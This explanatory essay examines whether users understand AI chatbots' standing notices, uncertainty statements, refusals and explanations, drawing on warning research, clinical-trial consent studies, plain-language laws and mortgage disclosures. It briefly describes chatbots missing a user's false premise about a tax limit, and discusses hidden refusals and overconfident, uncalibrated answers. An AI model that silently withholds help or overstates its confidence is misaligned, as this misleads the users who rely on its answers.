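# Do users understand what AI systems tell them about limits and risks?

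## What it means to understand a warning, a refusal or an explanation

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes give wrong answers, which can read exactly like right ones. Their developers try to reduce these errors. They also try to protect users through notices that the system makes mistakes, phrases that mark an answer as uncertain, refusals to help with some requests, and reasons that users can examine. How well these messages protect users depends at least partly on how users interpret them. Researchers in product warnings, medicine and consumer law have long studied how people interpret other kinds of text, and people who study AI messages have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

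In September 2025 the British consumer organization Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. One question contained a deliberate error: "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" An Isa is a tax-free British savings account, and the most a person could pay in each year was £20,000. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the whole £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. ChatGPT carries a fixed notice, quoted in Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

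Suppose a saver with £25,000 in the bank gets the wrong answer with that notice on the screen. For the notice to protect her, she has to realize that its general remark about mistakes applies to this particular answer, however fluent. She has to count a tax limit as "important info" and know that the tax authority's website can settle it, while a follow-up question to the same chatbot may not. She also has to suspect a figure that she typed herself, though nothing in the notice would lead her to do so. If she checks anything, it will probably be the chatbot's suggestions about funds and accounts, which may be sensible for someone whose limit really is £25,000.

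The makers count on users to check the answers. Google told Laughlin in reply that the Gemini app has built-in reminders to double-check, and Microsoft said it encourages people to verify Copilot's answers. In 2026 Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five chatbots. ChatGPT recommended a pensions advice service that no longer exists, and Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted tax rates that had lapsed in October 2024. In response, Google again mentioned its reminders, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mentioned the links users can check.

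### From message to action

Researchers who study warnings describe a series of steps between a message and safe behavior. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents a model in which a message passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, and then through the receiver's attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation before it affects behavior. A later version, reproduced in *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, divides attention into noticing the message and staying with it long enough to take it in. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* adapts the model to computer security and adds steps after comprehension. The user must know what to do about the hazard, remember it, and recognize new situations in which it applies.

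When an AI system's maker displays a message, the user has to notice it, read it, understand it, believe it, apply it to the case at hand and act. A saver asking a chatbot about her Isa limit can drop out at any of these steps. She may never look at the notice, or she may read it and take "mistakes" to mean typing errors. She may understand it but dismiss it as something the lawyers wanted. Or she may believe that chatbots get facts wrong without realising that her Isa limit is a fact the chatbot could get wrong.

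Small losses add up quickly along such a chain. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic for 1,000 users who each receive a wrong answer.

| Step | Share of those still in the chain who pass (invented) | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| The maker displays the notice | 100% | 1,000 |
| The user notices it | 70% | 700 |
| The user reads it | 80% | 560 |
| The user understands it | 60% | 336 |
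| The user believes it | 75% | 252 |
| The user applies it to this answer | 50% | 126 |
| The user acts, by checking | 70% | 88 |

At least half of the people who reach each step go on to the next, yet only 88 users in 1,000 check the answer. Rewriting the notice so that every reader understood it would raise that number only to 147, because people would still drop out at the later steps. A company that recorded only whether the notice appeared would count all 1,000 users as successes.

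Cranor warns that users may skip or repeat steps in the table. For example, someone who checks every figure out of habit is safe without having read any notice. Users also have to do more with some messages than with others. Cranor observes that when software shows a warning only after detecting a hazard, users need not work out when the warning applies. With a notice that is always on the screen, they have to identify the dangerous answer themselves.

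### Comprehension and its neighbors

Comprehension, or understanding, means that the reader takes the intended meaning from a message and can apply it to her own situation. She needs only the ability to apply it, so a saver who could say, if asked, that the notice covers tax limits has understood it, even if she doesn't think of it when it applies. Wogalter and colleagues likewise measure comprehension against the meaning the warning's designer intended, so somebody has to write that meaning down before anyone can test for it.

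*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) is a study of the page a web browser shows when a connection may not be private. It lists three things an informed user would know: the threat comes from somebody on the network and not from the website, the data at risk are those held on that website, and some of these warnings are false alarms. A tester can use a list like this to mark a reader's answers right or wrong.

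Disclosure is a much weaker standard than understanding, because it requires only that information be available, whether or not anybody reads it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. The airline had disclosed the rule, but that did not mean the customer knew it. Readability, which people often estimate from word and sentence length, also describes the text rather than what the reader understands. A ten-year-old can read the words "Check important info," but even an accountant may not know which info they cover.

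Trust is an attitude toward the system, roughly the expectation that its answers will be good. A warning meant to lower trust can raise it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty and so feel reassured. A user who reacts this way understands the words but not that they call for caution.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three responses to doubtful answers that studies often treat as one. One is skepticism, which means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Users can be skeptical without having understood any message. Someone who disbelieves everything a computer produces would reject Gemini's correct answer of £20,000 along with ChatGPT's mistake.

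Verification is checking the answer against another source, and Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempting it from succeeding. The saver may understand the notice and search the web, but find a forum post that repeats the wrong limit and believe it. Reliance is letting the answer affect one's decision, and it is appropriate when people use correct answers and disregard incorrect ones. On the last evening of the tax year, a saver may know that she should check the answer and still transfer the money without checking.

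Adherence means doing what a warning advises, whether or not the user knows why. Felt and colleagues redesigned a browser's warning page with a bright button for the safe choice. Many more users turned back from the risky site, but comprehension of the warning stayed low.

Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance, and that few measured skepticism directly. If people rely less on wrong answers after seeing a message, they may have understood it, or they may have become warier of everything. To tell which, researchers would also need to check whether people relied less on right answers, or ask them what they took the message to mean.

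### Four kinds of message

A standing notice is a fixed warning that appears regardless of the answer. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes ChatGPT's general disclaimer as independent of the model's responses. Because the same words accompany right and wrong answers, they give a reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another. She can still learn from the notice that any answer may be wrong, however confident it sounds, and that she should check anything important elsewhere.

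The notice's wording leaves her to work out much of that herself. Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as "CAUTION", the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. ChatGPT's notice names the hazard in general terms and gives an instruction without explaining how to follow it. It has no signal word and mentions no consequences. Wogalter and colleagues allow designers to omit a part that the others make obvious, and perhaps everyone can guess the consequences of a mistake. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page that users have to find for themselves, includes the line "Confidence isn't reliability" and describes typical errors, such as wrong dates, invented citations and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions.

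An uncertainty statement concerns a particular answer or part of one. A chatbot might write, "The limit is probably £20,000, but it may have changed this year." The reader has to understand roughly how likely "probably" means, apply it to the limit and not to the investment advice that follows, and recognise that checking the current year's figure would settle the matter. The system's stated confidence also has to match how often its statements turn out to be right, which is called calibration. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks for this. If a system attaches "almost certainly" to claims that are right half the time, a reader who understands the phrase correctly will overestimate their reliability by as much as the system does.

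In a refusal, the system declines all or part of a request. Some of the protection this gives doesn't depend on the user understanding it. Someone who asks how to make a poison and is refused doesn't get the recipe, even if he misunderstands the reply. But an ordinary user needs to know that the system is withholding something, which part it is withholding, and that help may exist elsewhere. Otherwise she may conclude that her question has no answer. Anthropic wants Claude to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

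In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer has told the system to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The approved reply gives the distance as about 150 million kilometers and includes a note that the system cannot answer in miles. OpenAI classes the same figure without that note as misleading. A response that withholds or weakens help without telling the user is a hidden refusal, and it gives the user no message to understand or act on.

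An explanation gives reasons for an answer or a decision. To understand it, the reader must follow the reasons well enough to judge whether they support the conclusion, and notice the assumptions behind them. Suppose a chatbot explains that the saver should split her £25,000 between cash and shares because she may need some of the money soon. The reasoning is fine, but it relies on a limit that does not exist. A reader who is convinced by the explanation has understood the argument but missed the false assumption, which could hurt her.

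### The argument for treating understanding as a safety property

Engineers use the term safety property for a feature of a system whose failure can lead to harm, and which they therefore specify and test. Makers can prevent some harm from wrong answers before the user sees anything, for instance by having the system draw its answers from a checked database or by having a person review them. Blanchard and colleagues call these system-side responses, and they ask nothing of the reader. Notices, source links and expressions of uncertainty are user-side responses. The argument concerns those:

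1. Some safeguards on AI systems work only through the user's understanding.
2. Where a safeguard works only in that way, a failure of understanding is a failure of the safeguard.
3. Makers should specify and test the things on which a safeguard depends.
4. So, for these safeguards, makers should specify what users are to understand, and test whether they do.

The argument depends on the word "only" in the first premise. Let *u* be the share of users who understand a message, *a* the share of those who then act safely, and *b* the share of the others who act safely anyway. The share of all users who act safely is *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*. The premise means that, for some messages, *b* is no higher than it would be without the message. A prominent safe button can raise *b*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of users understand and 80% of those act safely. If 10% of the rest act safely,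 the total is 31%. If the design raises that 10% to 60%, the total becomes 66%, without improving anyone's understanding. Browser warnings are directly relevant to which AI messages, if any, fit the premise.

The argument also depends on people misunderstanding often enough to matter, and on understanding making a difference to what they do. Studies of consent to clinical trials address how often people misunderstand. If people who understand an uncertainty statement rely on wrong answers just as much as people who don't, testing comprehension would measure something unrelated to harm.

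Another assumption is that understanding can be specified and measured. Standards bodies have done this for the pictorial symbols on warning signs. Wogalter and colleagues report minimum comprehension levels of 67% in an international standard and 85% in an American one. It is much harder to define what counts as understanding an explanation of a tax answer than a picture of a falling rock, and somebody would have to choose the threshold.

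Even if the clarity of a notice can be measured, achieving it may cost too much. Cranor notes that warnings experts treat a warning as a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot feasibly remove, so money spent on making a notice clearer competes with money spent on making the answers right. Making a notice clearer can also mean leaving information out. Wogalter and colleagues want the description of a hazard to be complete, but also short enough that people will bother to read it.

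## Consent to clinical trials: what participants understood

People who join a clinical trial usually get much more help understanding its risks than a chatbot user gets understanding a notice. They receive a written form, a member of the research team explains it, and they can ask questions before they sign. Researchers have been testing what people understand from consent forms since at least 1969, and their results give a rough estimate of how often people misunderstand even when others try to inform them.

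### What participants are supposed to know

The Nuremberg Code, which judges issued in 1947 in response to Nazi medical experiments, requires research subjects to have enough "knowledge and comprehension" to make an "enlightened decision." Later guidelines kept that requirement and lengthened the list of things subjects must know. In *Informed Consent* (2021), the philosophers Millum and Bromwich count 26 items that international guidelines from 2016 require researchers to disclose, including the study's purpose and procedures, its risks and benefits, the alternatives to taking part, and what happens if the research injures someone. Nine more apply in particular circumstances. The guidelines also require researchers to make sure that participants have adequately understood this information. Millum and Bromwich interpret "adequately" modestly. For risks, it might mean having a rough idea of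 how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) describes consent to research as a way to respect people's right to decide for themselves and to protect them from harm. Disclosure does little for either purpose if participants don't understand it. A patient who doesn't understand that a trial involves repeated biopsies can't decide to avoid them, even though she probably knows better than any doctor how much she would mind them.

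### How much they understood

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of 135 groups of trial participants, or of parents who had consented for their children. Each study used its own questions, in a questionnaire or an interview. Some researchers questioned participants before they had signed, and others waited five years. For each item, Tam and colleagues estimated the average share of participants who understood it. The table gives most of their results. A placebo is a dummy treatment, and randomization means assigning treatments by chance.

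| What participants had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
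| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Only half of participants understood randomization, perhaps because the idea is unfamiliar. About one in four did not know that they could leave the trial, although understanding that takes no scientific background. People with less education were less likely to understand randomization, placebos and the right to withdraw. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the benefits or to name a risk.

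The scores also depend on how researchers asked. Participants did worse on several items, including the study's purpose and the right to withdraw, when they had to answer in their own words. Tam and colleagues suspect that closed questions overstate understanding, because people can choose a plausible option without thinking it through. Participants tested later were also less likely to be able to name a risk, so some of what these studies count as misunderstanding may be forgetting. Forgetting hardly matters for a risk that someone weighed properly before signing, but participants need to remember their right to withdraw in order to use it.

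Tam and colleagues found no significant change in participants' understanding of any item over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its limit, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement. The confidence intervals were 10 to 30 points wide and the questions differed from study to study, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest improvement, though it is less likely to have missed a large one.

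In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies, leaving out interviews and any study whose questionnaire they could not examine. They reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that only a small minority of patients understood randomization, among other things. This is hard to reconcile with the results they list. In five of the eight studies with a figure for randomization, at least half of the participants understood it. Their review is better evidence of how widely the results vary. In an Argentine study, 10% of participants understood randomization, compared with 96% in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In Mali, 85% of urban participants in a malaria vaccine study knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural ones. An average across such different groups is a poor guide to what participants in a particular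 trial will understand.

Results vary just as much in newer studies of consent outside clinical trials. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026), 275 Romanian adults read about a hypothetical diagnostic procedure and correctly answered an average of 6.81 out of eight multiple-choice questions. Most had degrees, though, and none was about to undergo the procedure. Participants in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia did far worse. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* (2024) reports that only 26.3% knew the survey was for research, and 27% knew they could withdraw. Some may have thought the survey was the start of relief work.

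### Mistaking research for treatment

Patients in clinical trials often make a similar mistake. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) traces the term "therapeutic misconception" to interviews that Appelbaum and colleagues published in 1982. They had interviewed psychiatric patients who did not understand the difference between research and treatment.

A doctor treating a patient chooses a drug and adjusts the dose to suit her. In a trial, as *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) explains, chance may determine the drug, and the trial's rules may limit the dose and restrict other treatments. She may also have extra scans or biopsies that serve only to produce data.

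The patients in the 1982 study could describe randomization, placebos and the trial's other methods in theory. But *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) quotes one who, when interviewers asked how treatment would be chosen in practice, answered "I hope it isn't by chance." This participant expected that each person would probably get the medication they needed. Someone like this could read the whole consent form, pass a quiz on the meaning of randomization, and still not understand that it applied to their own treatment. Chatbot users can likewise understand what a notice says without applying it to their own conversations.

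Studies of cancer patients have found the same pattern. In an American study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska review, all 50 patients knew they were taking part in research and what it was for, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks. In a larger survey from 2001, which Millum and Bromwich cite, 29% of cancer trial participants agreed that the treatment under study had already been proved the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

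Across the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled, 62.4% of participants were free of the therapeutic misconception. That figure is less reliable than it looks because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, researchers have never settled on a consistent definition. *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians* distinguishes a false belief that the trial will tailor treatment to the individual from an unreasonable estimate of the likely benefit. The false belief about tailoring is easier to establish, because a patient who says she expects to get better may have misunderstood the odds, or she may know them and be hopeful.

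### Rating one's own understanding

A patient who believes the doctors will choose the best drug for her has no reason to feel confused, so if a researcher asks whether she understood the form, she will sincerely say yes.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska summarize a 2007 study in which Bertoli and colleagues compared how 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina rated their knowledge of a trial with how they scored on a test. About 84% recalled reading the whole consent form, and 51.4% (54 patients) rated their knowledge as high, but only 14.3% (15 patients) scored high on the test. Even if all 15 had rated their knowledge as high, the other 39 of the 54, or 72%, had overrated it.

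The size of this gap depends on where the researchers set the bar for a high score. Another 58.1% of the patients had intermediate scores, and if those had counted as high too, the patients as a group would have appeared to underrate their understanding. Comparing each person's self-rating with their score is more informative. In the Romanian study, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher, but the relationship was loose. Tănase and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between self-rated and tested understanding, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of their participants scored near the top, which may have weakened the correlation somewhat. Still, self-ratings seem too imprecise to identify the people who have misunderstood. If nearly all of a company's users said they understood its notice, the company would not know how many did.

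### What improved understanding

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 aids to understanding that researchers had tested in randomized trials. It reports the effect of each type of aid as a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the average scores of people with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1 means that the average person with the aid scores higher than about 84% of the people without it.

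The table also shows how many aids of each type produced a statistically significant gain, and the median gain in percentage points, calculated from the test scores Nishimura and colleagues list for each trial.

| Type of aid | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Significant gains | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced form (mostly simpler wording or better layout) | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 9 of 22 | 3 points |
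| Extended discussion | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 3 of 6 | 10.5 points |
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 5 of 16 | 4 points |
| Quiz with feedback | Not pooled | 1 of 3 | 11 points |

Better forms had by far the largest pooled effect of any aid, but that estimate comes from only 11 of the trials, and in eight of those people were imagining that they might join a study. The effect was 2.23 in the imaginary settings and 0.57 in the three real ones, where the interval (−0.06 to 1.19) includes zero. The median gain of 3 points is probably closer to what a research team could expect from rewriting its form. In a 1998 trial, Davis and colleagues brought a form down from college reading level to that of a 12-year-old, shortened it and added pictures. Readers' comprehension scores rose only from 56% to 58%.

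Extended discussion with participants seems to have worked better, although only six trials tested it. Nishimura and colleagues give two figures for its pooled effect, 0.53 in their summary and 1.03 in their results, both statistically significant. In one trial with 230 cancer patients, a telephone call from an oncology nurse raised scores from 66% to 83%. In another, elderly volunteers who had to retake a quiz if they got anything wrong scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others, though some of the difference may have come from practice with the questions.

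A consent form may not need a human to explain it. Bickmore and colleagues (2009) had a computerized character take people through one. Among people with adequate health literacy, both the character and a human explainer did better than the form alone, with no significant difference between the two. But that comparison included 18 people, too few to show that the character and the human were equally good.

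In the review, the aids reduced enrollment in only one of the trials that tracked it, and participants liked them at least as much as the usual procedure. This offers some reassurance to researchers who worry that a clearer explanation will put volunteers off.

### Does valid consent require comprehension?

Valid consent gives researchers permission to do things that would otherwise violate a person's rights, such as putting a needle in her arm. If it requires understanding, these findings have drastic implications:

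1. Consent to research is valid only if the participant understands what the researchers must disclose.
2. Many participants do not understand it.
3. So many participants have not given valid consent.
4. It is seriously wrong to do research on competent adults without their valid consent.
5. So a great deal of research is seriously wrong, and should stop until researchers can exclude the people who don't understand.

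Few people who think valid consent requires understanding act as though participants who don't understand have failed to consent. Millum and Bromwich describe a 2019 study in which Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand before they join a biobank, a store of samples for research. A third of prospective participants still did not understand all of it after reviewing the information and retaking the test. On several items, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who still did not understand.

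Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, rejects the first premise. He thinks it mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, and makes investigators wholly responsible for what participants understand. His argument, as Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reconstructs it, goes like this:

1. Participants need to understand a trial's risks and benefits so that they can protect their own interests.
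2. In some trials, the benefit that participants themselves can expect outweighs the risk, and independent reviewers have confirmed this.
3. Joining such a trial is in a participant's clinical interests whether or not she understands why.
4. So a competent adult who agrees freely after a proper disclosure gives valid consent to it, even if she misunderstands the risks and benefits.

Sreenivasan argues that consent is valid if researchers take reasonable steps to explain the trial and the participant knows what consenting means and roughly what will happen to her, such as injections.

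Bromwich objects that no trial fits the argument. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra blood tests or scans, which add risk without benefiting the patient. The few studies that need no extra procedures do offer patients a net benefit, so those patients are right to think that their care is aimed at their own good, and there is no misconception to excuse. This last conclusion does not seem to follow, because a patient in a randomized comparison of two standard drugs with no extra tests could still wrongly believe that her doctor had picked the drug for her.

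Millum and Bromwich also reject the first premise, for a different reason. They imagine a drug whose risks include A, B and C. In one case, the researcher knows only about A and B and tells the participant about both. In another, she knows about all three but doesn't mention C. In both cases she warns that there may be unknown risks, and the participant understands everything she says. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, even though he understands the same facts in both. So the researcher's conduct must be what invalidates his consent. By hiding C, she controls his decision in a way she has no right to.

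On this view, researchers must disclose any information they have that they have reason to think is relevant and judge that participants would reasonably expect to hear, in language participants can follow. Participants need to understand much less. They must know that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are agreeing to. For example, a patient who understands that a doctor will take his blood, and agrees, has consented even if he doesn't know why the doctor is taking it. He has not consented if he says yes because he mishears the request as a question about the traffic.

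Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) defends a more demanding requirement, that consent is valid only if people know the possible consequences and the alternatives. Dougherty starts from the premise that valid consent takes some minimum of mental capacity and freedom, even when the person asking for it can't provide them. If a patient signs a form because a third party is holding a gun to his head, his consent is invalid however well the doctor has behaved. Dougherty argues that knowledge is part of the same minimum, because people without it aren't in a good enough position to choose.

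In Dougherty's example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving him carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could free him safely, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing and killing him before they arrive. The medic and the refugee share no language. She gestures that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. She has explained as much as she can, but in Dougherty's view he has not validly consented, because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the engineers. She has to act in his best interests instead, as she would if he were unconscious.

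Dougherty thinks people understand enough to consent if they know the serious risks and the alternatives, though how well they must know them depends on the choice. This standard has to allow for risks that nobody knows about yet, or no one could consent to the first trial of a new drug. Gutmann Koch (2024) similarly wants the law on medical treatment to change so that doctors are responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

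The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes recent proposals by some philosophers that consent can be valid despite poor comprehension, provided that the person knows her comprehension is poor and wants to go ahead anyway. This would suit patients who prefer to leave the details to their doctors, but it would not cover many of the Argentine patients who rated their knowledge as high, since they did not know how much they had missed.

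The two sides are closer on what researchers should do when the stakes are high. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the trial, and barely skims the form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something in his brain, so his consent may be valid. But they think it may still be wrong to enroll him, because researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and that duty is stronger when people have more to lose. They would sometimes test understanding in cases like his.

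Their reason applies to AI messages more directly than the debate about validity does. A user who acts on a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine can suffer the same harm whether or not the notice gave her a fair chance to understand. Millum and Bromwich also warn that researchers risk making consent invalid if they keep using explanations they know people misunderstand when better ones are available.

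## Plain-writing laws, mortgage disclosures and browser warnings

Researchers questioned clinical trial participants to find out how much they misunderstood. Governments publish far more text than any clinical trial, but they have mostly regulated how officials write rather than tested what readers understand.

The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clear, concise, well-organized documents. It covers documents that people need to get a federal benefit or file their taxes, that describe a federal benefit or service, or that explain how to comply with a federal requirement. Agencies must also train their staff, name someone responsible for the writing, take comments from the public, and set up a process to oversee their own compliance.

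New Zealand followed in 2022. Rachel Boyack, the member of parliament behind the law, said it was based on the American one (RNZ, 2022). The *Plain Language Act 2022* defines plain language as language that suits its intended audience and is "clear, concise, and well organised." A department's online guide to its services must meet that standard, but an email to a single applicant need not. Agencies must take "reasonable steps" to comply, appoint plain language officers, and report every year to the Public Service Commissioner, who reports to a minister. They owe this duty only to the Commissioner or their own minister, so a citizen who can't understand a form can't sue over it.

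In its first annual report, an agency has to describe the officers it appointed, what it told its staff, the training it gave them, and its compliance. Neither country's law requires agencies to test documents on readers, though Europe requires this for medicine leaflets, so evidence that readers now understand more is hard to find.

New Zealand's government has been trying to repeal its Plain Language Act since 2025. In *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill Passes First Reading*, the public service minister, Judith Collins, called the Act a waste of time and money. The official statement accompanying the bill, the Public Service Commission's *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025), gives the government's view that the activities the Act requires do not directly contribute to better use of plain language. It lists no review or evaluation to support that view, and no analysis of the likely costs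 and benefits. The Commissioner's reports for 2023 and 2024 summarized what agencies were doing. The arts funding body Creative New Zealand described the Act's positive impact on its work in a letter to Parliament on the *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025), but the letter is evidence of the agency's efforts and doesn't show whether its readers noticed a difference. So Parliament has been debating whether to keep the law without knowing whether it worked. In early September 2026, the New Zealand Parliament's page on the *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* showed the bill at its second reading, with the Act still in force. The American law also remains in force.

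### What a readability formula measures

Questioning readers takes time and money, and a formula takes neither. Kincaid and colleagues developed one of the best-known formulas for the US Navy in 1975. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Some laws require documents to meet a readability score. Pennsylvania was the first state to require that car insurance policies score no higher than ninth grade, the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old.

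The notice "AI can make mistakes. Verify the results." has seven words in two sentences, or 3.5 words per sentence, and 12 syllables, or about 1.71 per word. In the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula, the sentence-length term is 1.37 and the syllable term is 20.23. Adding them and subtracting 15.59 gives a grade of 6.0, so an average 12-year-old should be able to read the notice. The table gives the scores for this notice and three variants, the last of which includes an invented error rate.

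| Notice | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can make mistakes. Verify the results. | 3.5 | 1.71 | 6.0 |
| AI can't make mistakes. Verify the results. | 3.5 | 1.71 | 6.0 |
| AI can make mistakes. Check the results. | 3.5 | 1.43 | 2.6 |
| This tool gets about one tax question in five wrong. Look up any figure on the tax office's website before you act on it. | 12 | 1.33 | 4.8 |

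The second notice means the opposite of the first but gets the same score. Changing "Verify" to "Check" lowers the score by more than three grades, though almost every adult who understands one word understands the other. Only the last notice specifies which results to check, where to check them and how often they are wrong. A company that picked its notice by score would choose the third, which includes none of this information.

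Longer texts have the same problem, though less severely. In one before-and-after example of plain writing, the reading level of an official rule about repaying people's expenses drops from grade 13.5 to grade 8. The new version begins, "If you get a payment from a collateral source, we will reduce our payment." This is an improvement, but a reader who doesn't know that her own insurer might be a "collateral source" still can't tell whether the rule applies to her.

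A bad readability score is still useful, because long sentences full of long words usually give readers trouble, and a writer can find them with a formula in seconds.

### The case against mandatory disclosure

Plain-writing laws rest on the hope that people will read official text and use it. Two American law professors think that hope is misplaced for nearly every law that makes one party give information to another, from loan terms to the online conditions that people click through. The argument of Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and of their later book, runs roughly like this:

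1. Lawmakers mandate disclosure in order to inform people and so improve their decisions.
2. Studies in many fields show that it usually does neither.
3. It fails because of the politics of lawmaking, the incentives of those who have to disclose, and above all readers' limited ability to use what they receive.
4. Better forms do not remove these causes, so nobody can fix disclosure by redesigning it.
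5. Disclosure also has unintended effects, which often harm the people it should help.
6. So lawmakers should stop relying on it, and work out which problems need regulation and what kind would help.

The causes in the third premise are easy to picture in the mortgage market. Legislators can pass a fee-disclosure law more easily than a cap on fees. A lender that profits from the fees has little reason to make them stand out. A borrower sees the disclosure form only a few times in her life, among many other papers. As for the fifth premise, a disclosure law could hurt her if it were passed instead of a cap, which would protect her whether or not she read the form.

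The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that good design cannot fix disclosure. If it could, the failures in the second premise would be a reason to write better forms, and the conclusion would not follow. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, says that disclosure "cannot be fixed" and has failed in "method after method." Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to "bite the bullet" and consider what would reduce the problem.

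Research on consent to clinical trials gives them some support, since better forms typically raised scores by only a few points. But several of the other aids raised scores by more, which is evidence against the view that nothing works. Experiments on mortgage forms test the fourth premise more directly.

### Redesigning the mortgage form

A 1968 law requires American lenders to disclose the cost of credit. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) examined whether borrowers understood these disclosures. Lacko and Pappalardo were economists at the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency.

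The researchers first interviewed 36 people who had taken out a mortgage in the previous four months and brought the paperwork with them. Some had spent a lot of time comparing offers, but many had loans that cost significantly more than they believed or carried penalties they had not known about. A few seemed to learn the terms of their loan during the interview.

In the experiment, 819 recent borrowers in 12 places around the country looked at forms for two hypothetical loans and answered questions about them. Half used the existing forms, and half used a three-page prototype that Lacko and Pappalardo had designed from scratch. The prototype put all the key costs on the first page and left out less important information. Borrowers answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. The prototype raised scores by 16 percentage points for simple loans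 and 22 for complicated ones, and it helped borrowers with good and poor credit about equally.

| What borrowers had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| That the loan included optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| That refinancing in two years would bring a penalty | 68% | 44% |
| The amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
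| Which of two loans was less expensive | 37% | 24% |
| A large "balloon" payment at the end | 30% | 30% |
| The annual percentage rate (APR) | 20% | 5% |

Part of the gain came from adding facts that the old forms lacked, such as the size of the penalty for paying the loan off early. But the old forms that Lacko and Pappalardo tested already included more information than the law required. Forms that met only the legal minimum would probably have left borrowers more confused.

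The balloon payment result is the most worrying. In one example of the prototype form, the borrower pays $1,254.95 a month for almost ten years and then owes $190,568.38 in a single payment. The form gives this figure on its first page, with an explanation beside it. Three in ten borrowers still overlooked such a payment, the same share as with the old forms, and could lose their home as a result.

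The prototype was also better at helping people find a figure than understand it. With it, 95% could identify the APR, which combines interest with other charges, but only 41% knew why the APR and the interest rate sometimes differ, up from 21%. This difference between finding and understanding may partly explain why the mortgage forms produced a much larger gain than most rewritten consent forms. A borrower can find the loan amount on the page, while a patient has to understand that her drug will be chosen at random.

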